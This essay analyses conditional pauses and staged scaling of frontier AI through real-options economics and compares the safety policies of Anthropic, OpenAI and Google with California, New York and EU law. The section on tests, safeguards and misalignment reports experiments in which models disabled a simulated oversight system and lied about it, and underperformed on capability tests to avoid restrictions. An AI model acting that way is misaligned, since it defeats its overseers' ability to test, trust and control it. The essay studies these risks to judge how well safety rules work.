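# Conditional pauses and staged scaling of frontier AI as rules for using an irreversible option

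## How frontier AI is scaled, tested and held back

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers keep making these models more capable, and some of their new abilities could do harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Since 2023, companies and governments have put forward plans to build such models in steps, usually called staged scaling, and to stop when tests show danger, usually called conditional pauses. Both are rules about an irreversible choice, and they raise the question of when to act now and when to wait and learn more, which economists have long asked about mines, factories and forests.

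Three companies do much of the work at the frontier. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an outside research organisation, tests such models and examines how the companies handle risk. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does similar testing. In 2025 it tested two models on the skills a program would need to copy itself onto new machines. Both did well at obtaining computing power but had uneven results on the other skills, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

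Outside assessors depend on what a company lets them see and publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to non-public information and kept the right to redact it. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

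### How developers make a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which together turn an input into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set the weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and audio. The training program compares each prediction with what actually followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make the same mistake less likely. The average size of the error is the pretraining loss, so a lower loss means a better predictor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this process as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

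The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer gives the model tasks, scores its outputs, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from people's judgements or from automatic checks, such as whether code runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants.

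Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a model much more capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. A limit on pretraining loss would have treated the two models alike.

An AI system can also become more capable after training ends, without any change to the model's weights. A developer can let the model work longer on a problem and write out intermediate steps before it answers, or connect it to a web browser, a memory and other tools. A test result therefore applies only to the set-up tested, and someone may later find one in which the model can do more.

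### Compute, effective compute and scaling

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. By late 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and the compute behind the biggest models had been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Scaling means increasing inputs such as compute, data and model size to get a more capable model. For years that mostly meant bigger pretraining runs, but more recently developers have also scaled up reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while it answers.

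The number of operations used in training is a poor guide to capability over time, because methods and data improve. If a new training method reaches the same level of ability with a third of the compute, a run of 10²⁶ operations with the new method is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁶ with the old one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the efficiency gain multiplied by training compute. OpenAI once compared it to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012.

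Published estimates of the yearly gain for pretraining range from about 1.1 times to 300 times, including error bars. The Epoch AI essay's best guess for all of training is around 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At all but the very lowest of these rates, a fixed ceiling on raw operations allows noticeably stronger models each year. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so a ceiling at that level would not have stopped them. The pace has also picked up, with OpenAI's pretraining loss falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) show in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

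### Four acts that a developer can hold back

"Stopping AI" can mean several things, because bringing a model into use involves a series of separate decisions. The first is whether to start a training run or let one continue. There is no model to misuse or steal until a run produces one. The weights are then stored as files on the developer's machines, and a thief who copies them has the model even if the developer has decided not to release it.

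The next decision is whether to use the finished model inside the company. Outsiders tend to overlook this decision because no product appears, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little the public and policymakers know about systems in internal use. Internal use matters because frontier companies want AI research done more than any other work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly being used to build their own successors. If a company withholds a model from sale but uses it in its own laboratory, that use may do more to bring on the next model than selling it would have.

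The developer can then offer the model to customers through a website or a programming interface. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can watch for misuse, close accounts, change the filters or withdraw the product. Publishing the weights ends that control. Anyone can then download the model and run it without monitoring, safeguards become easier to remove, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

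A company that promises to hold back one of these acts has not necessarily promised to hold back the others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight, and the two groups of companies are not identical.

### Tests, safeguards and misalignment

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause, or help someone cause, a specific kind of serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, gives the example of a test for biological attacks in which novices attempt a harmless simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Such tests are slow and expensive, so developers also rely on written questions and automated tasks, which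 are quicker but less realistic.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Early language models seemed poor at adding large numbers until researchers prompted them to work step by step, and then performance jumped without new training. Testers who skip such techniques get a score that is too low. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, including step-by-step prompting and taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Even so, a low score shows only that the testers did not find the ability with the methods they used.

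Safeguards are measures to keep a capable model from doing harm. In October 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse: controls on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when someone gets past the other layers. Separate security measures protect the model's weights from theft. None of these measures is completely reliable, and users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into parts that look harmless.

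A misaligned model has goals that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. In one laboratory experiment, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about having done so. In other experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes this second finding, and notes that models increasingly recognise when they are in a test. A plan to stop when a test shows danger could therefore fail, because a model might score low to avoid the restrictions. The experiments used contrived settings, and it is much less clear how often anything similar happens in ordinary testing.

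### The hazard rate

Adding up danger over time helps in comparing plans. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. A rate of 0.01 a month, held for a year, gives a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12.

That sum is not quite a probability. A later month can bring a first catastrophe only if all the earlier months have passed safely, so plain addition counts some cases twice. If H is the cumulative hazard, the chance of getting through the period safely is e^(−H), and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). With H at 0.12 this comes to 0.113, or about 11 per cent. Multiplying out twelve separate months, each with a 99 per cent chance of safety, gives almost the same answer. The gap between the sum and the probability is small when the hazard is small, and it widens as the hazard grows:

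| Hazard rate per month | Months | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 12 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.005 | 24 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.02 | 12 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 0.01 | 60 | 0.60 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 120 | 1.20 | 70% |

Hazards are useful because, unlike probabilities, they can be added. A single event with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, such as switching on a much stronger model, contributes −ln(0.95), or about 0.051. Adding that to a year at 0.01 a month gives a total of 0.171, which converts to a chance of just under 16 per cent. The table's second row shows that halving the monthly hazard does not reduce the total risk if the period of danger lasts twice as long. All these rates are invented for the arithmetic, because no one has a record of AI catastrophes from which to measure real ones.

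### Rules for going on and stopping

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. An if-then commitment is a promise to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay if they are not. A conditional pause is a halt to development or deployment that begins only when a stated trigger occurs, such as a test result or an incident. Staged scaling means raising capability in limited steps, with a test and a decision after each.

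A family crossing a frozen lake on foot might walk twenty metres at a time and drill a hole after each stretch to measure the ice, which is staged scaling. Before setting out, they agree on a threshold of ten centimetres and make an if-then commitment to go on only with ropes and boards if the ice is thinner than that. If the boards are still in the car when they first find thinner ice, they stop where they are until somebody has fetched them, which is a conditional pause.

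In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In Kaplan's summary, developers would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone, which makes the proposal a form of staged scaling with a conditional pause at every step.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may impose useless or harmful measures, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. Plans like this try to avoid the dilemma by settling in advance what evidence will count and what will follow from it, so that nobody has to halt before there is a reason to. Such a rule may still fail to keep an irreversible choice open. Tests may happen to miss a danger, or harm may occur between one test and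 the next. The danger may grow during a pause, and earlier steps may have become harder to reverse. A developer racing a rival may not stop at all.

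## Scaling as an option: what is exercised and what waiting is worth

An option is the right, but not the obligation, to take an action now or later. The best-known kind is the call option on a share, which lets its owner buy the share at a fixed price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares it with the position of a firm that could build a factory. The firm can pay the building cost today or later to get an asset whose future value nobody knows. Exercising an option means taking the action. A firm that builds "kills" its option, in Pindyck's word. It has spent money it cannot recover and lost the chance to see first how the market turns out.

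A developer with the chips, data and staff to train a stronger model holds an option on that model. Training, internal use, release and publication can each count as exercising the option, depending on what the developer is holding back. The developer can delete a model, switch it off or withdraw it from sale, but it cannot undo research the model has already done or harm customers have caused with it, or recover copies in other people's hands.

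If a government can block a training run, it and the developer may jointly hold the option to scale. The owner of a share option can lose no more than they paid for the option and the share, but a developer could cause losses far greater than its own investment, and most of those losses would fall on a much larger group of people who have no say in the decision.

According to Pindyck, waiting has value only if the action is irreversible and the firm could still take it later. If the firm must build today or never, it should build whenever the benefits exceed the costs.

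### Quasi-option value

Much of this theory comes from the economics of wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that an efficient policy will often restrict activities with uncertain environmental costs. Henry (1974) made a parallel contribution in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, restates the Arrow and Fisher argument with a forest and two dates. Clearing the forest today brings an immediate benefit B₀. At the second date the planner learns which of two states of the world is true. In the bad state, which has probability p, cleared land brings a further, negative net benefit Bₓ, because the forest turns out to have been worth more. In the good state cleared land brings a gain. The discount rate is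 r.

If the planner could put the forest back at no cost, clearing today would make sense whenever B₀ was above zero. If the clearing is permanent, the condition is stricter:

B₀ + pBₓ/(1 + r) > 0

The gain in the good state does not appear in this condition because a planner who waits and then gets good news can still clear the forest at the second date and collect that gain. Only the possible bad news counts against acting early. The extra amount that today's benefit has to cover, −pBₓ/(1 + r), is the quasi-option value, which is what the planner gains by learning more before an irreversible choice. The "quasi" separates it from an older notion of option value that depends on people disliking risk, whereas the Arrow and Fisher result applies even to a planner who cares only about averages.

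### A worked example

Suppose that a developer could train and release a stronger model. With probability 0.9 the model is safe and brings a benefit of 10. With probability 0.1 it causes a loss of 60. Going ahead today is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3,

which is positive, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours going ahead.

Now suppose that one period of research would reveal for certain which kind of model it is. The developer waits, and goes ahead only if the news is good. A benefit one period away counts for 0.9 of the same benefit today, so waiting is worth

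0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) = 8.1.

Waiting is worth 5.1 more than going ahead. The quasi-option value is slightly larger, at 0.9 × 0.1 × 60 = 5.4, because it measures only the gain from learning. A developer who waited and learned nothing would end up with 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and learning raises that to 8.1. The delay itself reduces the value by 0.3, from 3 today to 2.7, which leaves a net gain of 5.1. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* splits the net gain from waiting into these two parts, one for information and one for postponement. Whether to wait depends only on the net gain, because learning can have value and still not make up for the delay.

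Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Case | Go ahead now | Wait one period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 3 | 8.1 |
| The wait reveals nothing | 3 | 2.7 |
| The loss is 600 | −51 | 8.1 |
| The loss is 5 | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| The chance of the loss is 1% | 9.3 | 8.9 |

A pause in which nobody learns anything only delays the benefits of scaling. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise says that delaying an environmental decision gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. With full learning, the size of the loss doesn't affect the value of waiting, because a developer who waits never suffers it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours going ahead whenever the chance of the loss of 60 is below about 14 per cent. If the developer can instead wait and learn fully, going ahead at once is right only when that chance is below about 1.6 per cent.

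If the truth took ten periods to emerge, waiting would be worth 3.1, still more than the 3 from going ahead. At eleven periods, it would be worth 2.8. These values assume that research gives a perfect answer, but real tests both miss dangers and raise false alarms.

The example also makes the choice all-or-nothing, while a developer can choose how large a model to train. When people can choose an amount, the prospect of learning does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, but not if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

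### How far benefits must exceed costs

In the two-period example, all the information arrives at once. For many projects it arrives gradually, and the decision-maker must judge how favorable the prospects should be before acting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) introduces this problem with a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. A government can postpone the canal and still build it later, but it cannot build the canal and then restore the ecology. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin.

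To find the margin, they let the value of the finished project, V, drift and fluctuate at random, while the cost of building it, I, stays fixed. The best rule is to wait until V reaches a hurdle V* and then invest at once:

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate, and σ is the volatility of the project's value, measured as the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The payout rate δ is the yearly income from the finished project, as a share of V, that the owner gives up by waiting.

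Pindyck derives the hurdle by showing that the option is worth aV^β, where a is a constant. At the hurdle, the option's value must equal the net payoff from investing, so aV*^β = V* − I. Their slopes with respect to V must also be equal, because otherwise investing slightly earlier or later would be worth more, and this gives βaV*^(β−1) = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives V*/β = V* − I, which rearranges to the rule above.

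In the standard case interest and payout are both 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent. Since σ² is then 0.04, β = ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2, and the hurdle is twice the cost. A project that costs 100 and is worth 150 today should wait. The published article, McDonald and Siegel (1986), likewise reports that a hurdle of twice the cost is best for reasonable values. Other values give quite different hurdles, here with interest still at 4 per cent:

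| Volatility | Payout | Hurdle as a multiple of cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 4% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 4% | 3.7 |
| 20% | 8% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 16% | 1.2 |

More uncertainty raises the hurdle, while greater losses from waiting lower it. Uncertainty also makes the option more valuable, so firms can pay more for options even as they become slower to exercise them. Pindyck gives the example of oil companies in the mid-1980s, which paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them after oil prices fell and became harder to predict. An AI developer that kept buying chips during a pause in training would be acting in much the same way.

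The factor of two should not be applied to AI, because it depends on the investor being able to observe the value continuously and losing no more than the building cost. A developer has no market price that reflects the risk of catastrophe, and the loss could be many times what the model cost to train. The direction of the effects does carry over. A developer that is very unsure what a stronger model would do should require a wider margin before training it, and one that would lose a lot by waiting should accept a narrower margin.

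### When each step buys the next

Staged scaling as a whole is a compound option, because exercising the option to take one step brings the option to take another.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when to continue such a project. In their main case, the manager pays for one stage at a time, learns a little more about the final benefit from each, and may stop at any time. The benefit arrives only after the last stage. Continuing can be right even when the expected final benefit is negative, because a manager who gets bad news will stop before incurring that loss. In the simplest version of their model, this becomes possible once the standard deviation of the benefit exceeds about 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing. For example, it can make sense for an oil company to pay for a seismic survey of an unpromising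 field, because the survey is cheap and the field may turn out better than it looks.

This argument for taking a next step applies only partly to staged scaling. A half-finished project in the Roberts and Weitzman model harms nobody, but a stage of scaling ends with a working AI model that someone could misuse or steal long before the final stage. Roberts and Weitzman also assume that news comes in small pieces, and they set aside research that can produce a sudden breakthrough. If an AI model gained a dangerous ability in one jump, the developer would have had no earlier warning that it should stop.

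*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that have opposite effects on whether to start or wait. Technical uncertainty concerns how hard a project will be, and only carrying out the project resolves it. In Pindyck's example, a first phase costs 1 dollar and has an even chance of finishing the job. Otherwise, a second phase costing 4 dollars is necessary. The finished project is worth 2.80 dollars and the expected total cost is 3 dollars, so a firm that committed to finishing would lose 0.20 dollars on average. If the firm can abandon the project when it turns out to need the second phase, the first phase is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.80 = 0.40 dollars. The firm should therefore start, and it would learn nothing by waiting.

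Input-cost uncertainty concerns prices and regulations that change whether or not the firm does anything. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next period, with equal probability. Investing now earns $0.20. Waiting and investing only if the cost falls earns 0.5 × ($3.20 − $2) = $0.60 on average, ignoring interest.

In AI, learning by doing means getting information by scaling up, and learning by waiting means getting it while the scale stays fixed. Developers may have to train a much stronger model to find out whether it would hide its abilities in tests. But it becomes clearer with time whether governments will agree on common rules, even if nobody trains anything. Pindyck also mentions a middle course for some projects, which is to pay for an engineering study before construction starts. The nearest equivalent for AI is to experiment on existing models,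 and much of the disagreement about pauses is about how much such experiments can reveal about future models.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that a small scaling step costing 0.5 would reveal at once whether the large step is safe. Taking the small step is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5, compared with 8.1 for a period of waiting, so learning by doing is better. But if the small step has its own 1 per cent chance of causing the loss of 60 and ending the project, its value drops to 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 60 − 0.5, or about 7.8. Waiting is then better again, so an experiment has to be much safer than the step it tests to be worth running.

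### Patches and pivots

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies option theory directly to AI companies. It tries to explain why a company releases nothing for a while, issues some small updates, pauses again and then releases a new base model. The firm can choose a patch, such as some fine-tuning or a price change, which is cheap and reversible, or a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse.

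The firm privately observes a measure of its technical and reputational standing, which drifts and fluctuates at random. The firm patches if the measure falls to a lower trigger and pivots if it climbs to an upper one. Each act moves the measure to a level between the two triggers, and the firm then does nothing until the measure reaches one of them again. Buhai finds the triggers with conditions like those behind the McDonald and Siegel hurdle.

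The firm also chooses how often to publish noisy results about performance and safety. If changing the publishing schedule is cheap enough, it does best to announce a short silence around each trigger. Buhai therefore predicts that published results will thin out just before a major release and then come in a burst, and sets out ways to test this. If the prediction is right, outsiders will get the least information just before the firm takes its least reversible step. The model covers commercial timing and has no term for catastrophe, so its triggers mark when a release is in the firm's commercial interest, which may be well before the release is safe.

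### What a pause spends

While a developer waits, people go without whatever good the model would have done. In the worked example, the first period of delay reduces the expected benefit of 9 by a tenth, or 0.9. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule that one should invest only when the loss from deferring exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses a laboratory that commits to a delay before releasing a model. The best delay is longer for larger jumps in capability, and it shortens in discrete steps as the loss from delay rises.

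A pause also uses up a developer's lead over its rivals. A developer six months ahead can stop for up to six months before a rival catches up, and a rival that does not stop makes waiting worth less to everyone. The developer does not get those months back. If it uses four of them on a false alarm, it has two left for a real one, so a trigger that fires too easily can leave the developer with too little lead to pause when the danger is real.

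The answer also depends on who bears the loss. In the example, going ahead at once is better whenever the loss is below 9. A company that would be bankrupt beyond a loss of 5, and so could lose no more than that, would value going ahead at 8.5 and waiting at 8.1. It would go ahead even if no one there were reckless or mistaken about the odds, although for society as a whole going ahead is worth 3 and waiting 8.1.

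### The argument in four premises

Waiting was worth 8.1 in the example because the developer learned the truth in time and acted on it. A staged rule for scaling AI has to secure the same things under much worse conditions. It preserves the option only if four premises hold:

1. Warning comes before the harm. The trigger has to fire while some lead time remains, meaning time between the trigger and the danger it warns of. A sudden jump in ability could leave none, and so could a model that did harm inside the company before anyone had tested it.

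2. The response is ready in time. If the necessary safeguards take twelve months to build and the lead time is three, somebody has to start building them nine months before the trigger fires, or the developer has to stay paused for those nine months.

3. The developer can undo or contain the step. This matters most where learning by doing is the only way to learn, because the evidence of danger then comes from a model that already exists.

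4. The holder does stop. Real warnings are ambiguous, and the company that has to interpret them may be losing its lead and may expect others to bear most of the harm.

If, for illustration, each premise has a 90 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, all four hold about 66 per cent of the time. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would then fall to about 3.4 per cent, which is a large improvement but far from the perfect screening in the example.

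A very early warning leaves time for a slow response, and good containment makes a late warning less dangerous. But if the developer will not stop, the rule works only when someone else, such as a government, has the power to stop it.

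## Capability thresholds and if-then commitments as written

Whether a developer has to stop depends on what it promised, and many company promises follow one pattern, the if-then commitment. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it through one example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

### One commitment, taken apart

The example concerns a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Because this describes what someone could do with the model rather than a test score, somebody has to decide what evidence would show that a model has this ability.

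The best evidence would come from a trial that nobody can run, in which novices with and without the model try to build and release a real weapon. Karnofsky lists easier substitutes. In one, a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over a chat channel. Testers can then use the transcripts to find where novices get stuck and turn those moments into quick automated questions.

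Most tests in use in 2024 were simpler still, such as sets of biology questions. These are much easier than the task they stand for, so a model that does badly on them would probably make a poor adviser, but one that does well might still be useless to a novice with a failing cell culture.

A commitment has to specify what the developer does when a test result is unclear. A developer that must act only on proof of danger can carry on, while one that must act unless it can rule the danger out has to stop. OpenAI took the stricter approach with Astra, a model it was developing in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks, so it paused the internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

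The required response in Karnofsky's example specifies two results and leaves the methods open. Determined users must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and a terrorist group must be very unlikely to get the weights, since the group could then remove the safeguards. To check the first result, Karnofsky suggests a "red team", a group that tries to break the safeguards and approves them only if it fails.

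Under the delay clause, a developer that cannot provide the safeguards should not deploy the model, or even store it. Developers have to store a model once they have trained it, so the clause also affects training. Karnofsky notes that it probably means pausing development when warning signs appear. Without the clause, a developer promises safeguards but does not commit to having them in place before the danger arises.

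A developer can resume only once its safeguards work. Waiting alone never satisfies this condition, because the model keeps its dangerous ability during the pause. Karnofsky wrote that nobody had solved the problem of making models reliably refuse harmful requests, and that there was no guarantee of a solution within any particular time. A developer that kept this commitment could have to pause for years.

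Company policies often add an escape clause that releases the developer from some of its duties in stated circumstances, usually when a rival has gone ahead without safeguards. Karnofsky's example has no such clause.

### What three companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, all have triggers much like Karnofsky's. They differ in what they require once a trigger is met.

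| Trigger | Safeguards | Hold on release | Hold on training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep existing protections or improve them | Not promised | Not promised |
| Anthropic: model replaces the rare experts needed to develop new types | Extend those protections to more uses | Not promised | Not promised |
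| Anthropic: model could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on monitoring and the level of risk | Not promised | Not promised |
| Anthropic: model automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests | Only in certain situations that depend on rivals | Only in the same situations |
| OpenAI: "High" ability in biology, chemistry or cyberattack | Security controls and protection against misuse | Yes, until safeguards are sufficient | No |
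| OpenAI: "Critical" ability in any tracked area | Safeguards during development as well | Yes | Yes, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google: critical level for weapons, cyberattack or manipulation | Security and protection against misuse | Yes, until Google judges the remaining risk acceptable | No, provided security is adequate |
| Google: critical level for AI research | The same, plus measures against misalignment | Yes, and also on high-risk internal use | No, provided security is adequate |

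Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For a model that could help develop new weapons, the industry recommendation includes security at roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research institute. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that commitment in the February 2026 rewrite.

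Under the current version, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. These rules specify who decides and what they disclose, but not what they must decide. Anthropic can also pause when its policy does not require it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November 2026.

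OpenAI's framework is the only one of the three that plainly requires a halt to development. The framework covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written down which safeguards would be good enough, but another passage requires working safeguards during development, so writing them down is not enough to continue. OpenAI still sets the standard, assesses itself against it and makes the final decision, with advice from an internal safety group.

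*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is strongest at the Critical level, for which OpenAI had no standard when it published the framework. This gap began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra as its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was already rewriting the framework by then.

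OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These are real restrictions, but a careless rival still sets the level of protection that OpenAI must exceed.

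Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If it finds the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold. Under Google's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, the company would put "further deployment or development" on hold or add other protocols if a model reached the thresholds before the safeguards were ready. In the 2026 version, safeguards against misuse are a condition of release but not of further development, which depends only on how well Google protects the weights. Google may accept security that matches what others apply to similar models. It can also count the added risk of releasing its own model as low if a comparable model is already public with few safeguards.

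In December 2025, METR counted all three companies among the eight with conditions for halting development, but Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions it read. Meta's policy has some of the firmest wording of those METR quotes. Meta would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

### Capability, risk, compute and incidents

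A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, as in Karnofsky's example. Developers can test for the capability before release, and outsiders with access can repeat the tests. The trigger does not account for how well the safeguards work, so the rule needs a separate condition for continuing.

A risk trigger depends on an estimate of how likely serious harm is once the safeguards are in place. Examples are Google's "acceptable" remaining risk and the "strong argument" for safety that Anthropic recommends to the industry. The same estimate can start and end a pause, which keeps the rule simple, and a developer can release a very capable model that it has contained well. But the estimate combines test results with guesses about attackers, rivals and future misuse. Two honest assessors could reach quite different answers, and an assessor who wants to go ahead can make optimistic guesses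 at many points. Anthropic warns in its own policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

Compute triggers can take effect before a model exists, because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will need. In company policies, they have mostly required a test rather than a halt. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, required a full reassessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute. Governments use compute to decide which companies a law covers. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose systemic risk.

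An incident trigger is something that has already gone wrong. In 2026, a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, involved OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI then paused some frontier training, including training related to Astra, while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the breach and Astra's test results as two separate signs of growing risk. An incident is hard to dismiss as an artefact of testing, but responding to it comes too late to prevent the harm it has already caused, so incident triggers suit dangers that are likely to appear first on a small scale. The 2025 framework provides for a review if there is evidence that safeguards are not working, but it does not require a halt after an incident.

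A single rule can use all four kinds. A rise in compute can prompt a test, the test can show a dangerous ability, a risk estimate can determine whether the safeguards are good enough for release, and an incident can reopen the decision. Most of the room for argument is in the third step.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The provision on thresholds, as quoted by METR, requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not set the thresholds or require a developer to stop on reaching one. If a developer commits to a halt in its framework and then does not halt, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

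A halt that appears only in a voluntary policy may have no legal force in California, because the duty may not apply to that document. Anthropic addresses the state's requirements in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose, and describes its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

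New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a large developer to deploy, though not to train, a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law and require developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

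The EU Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a halt. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model. However, each signatory proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Act also allows the European Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power concerns models on the market, so it could be harder to use on a model that a company keeps to itself.

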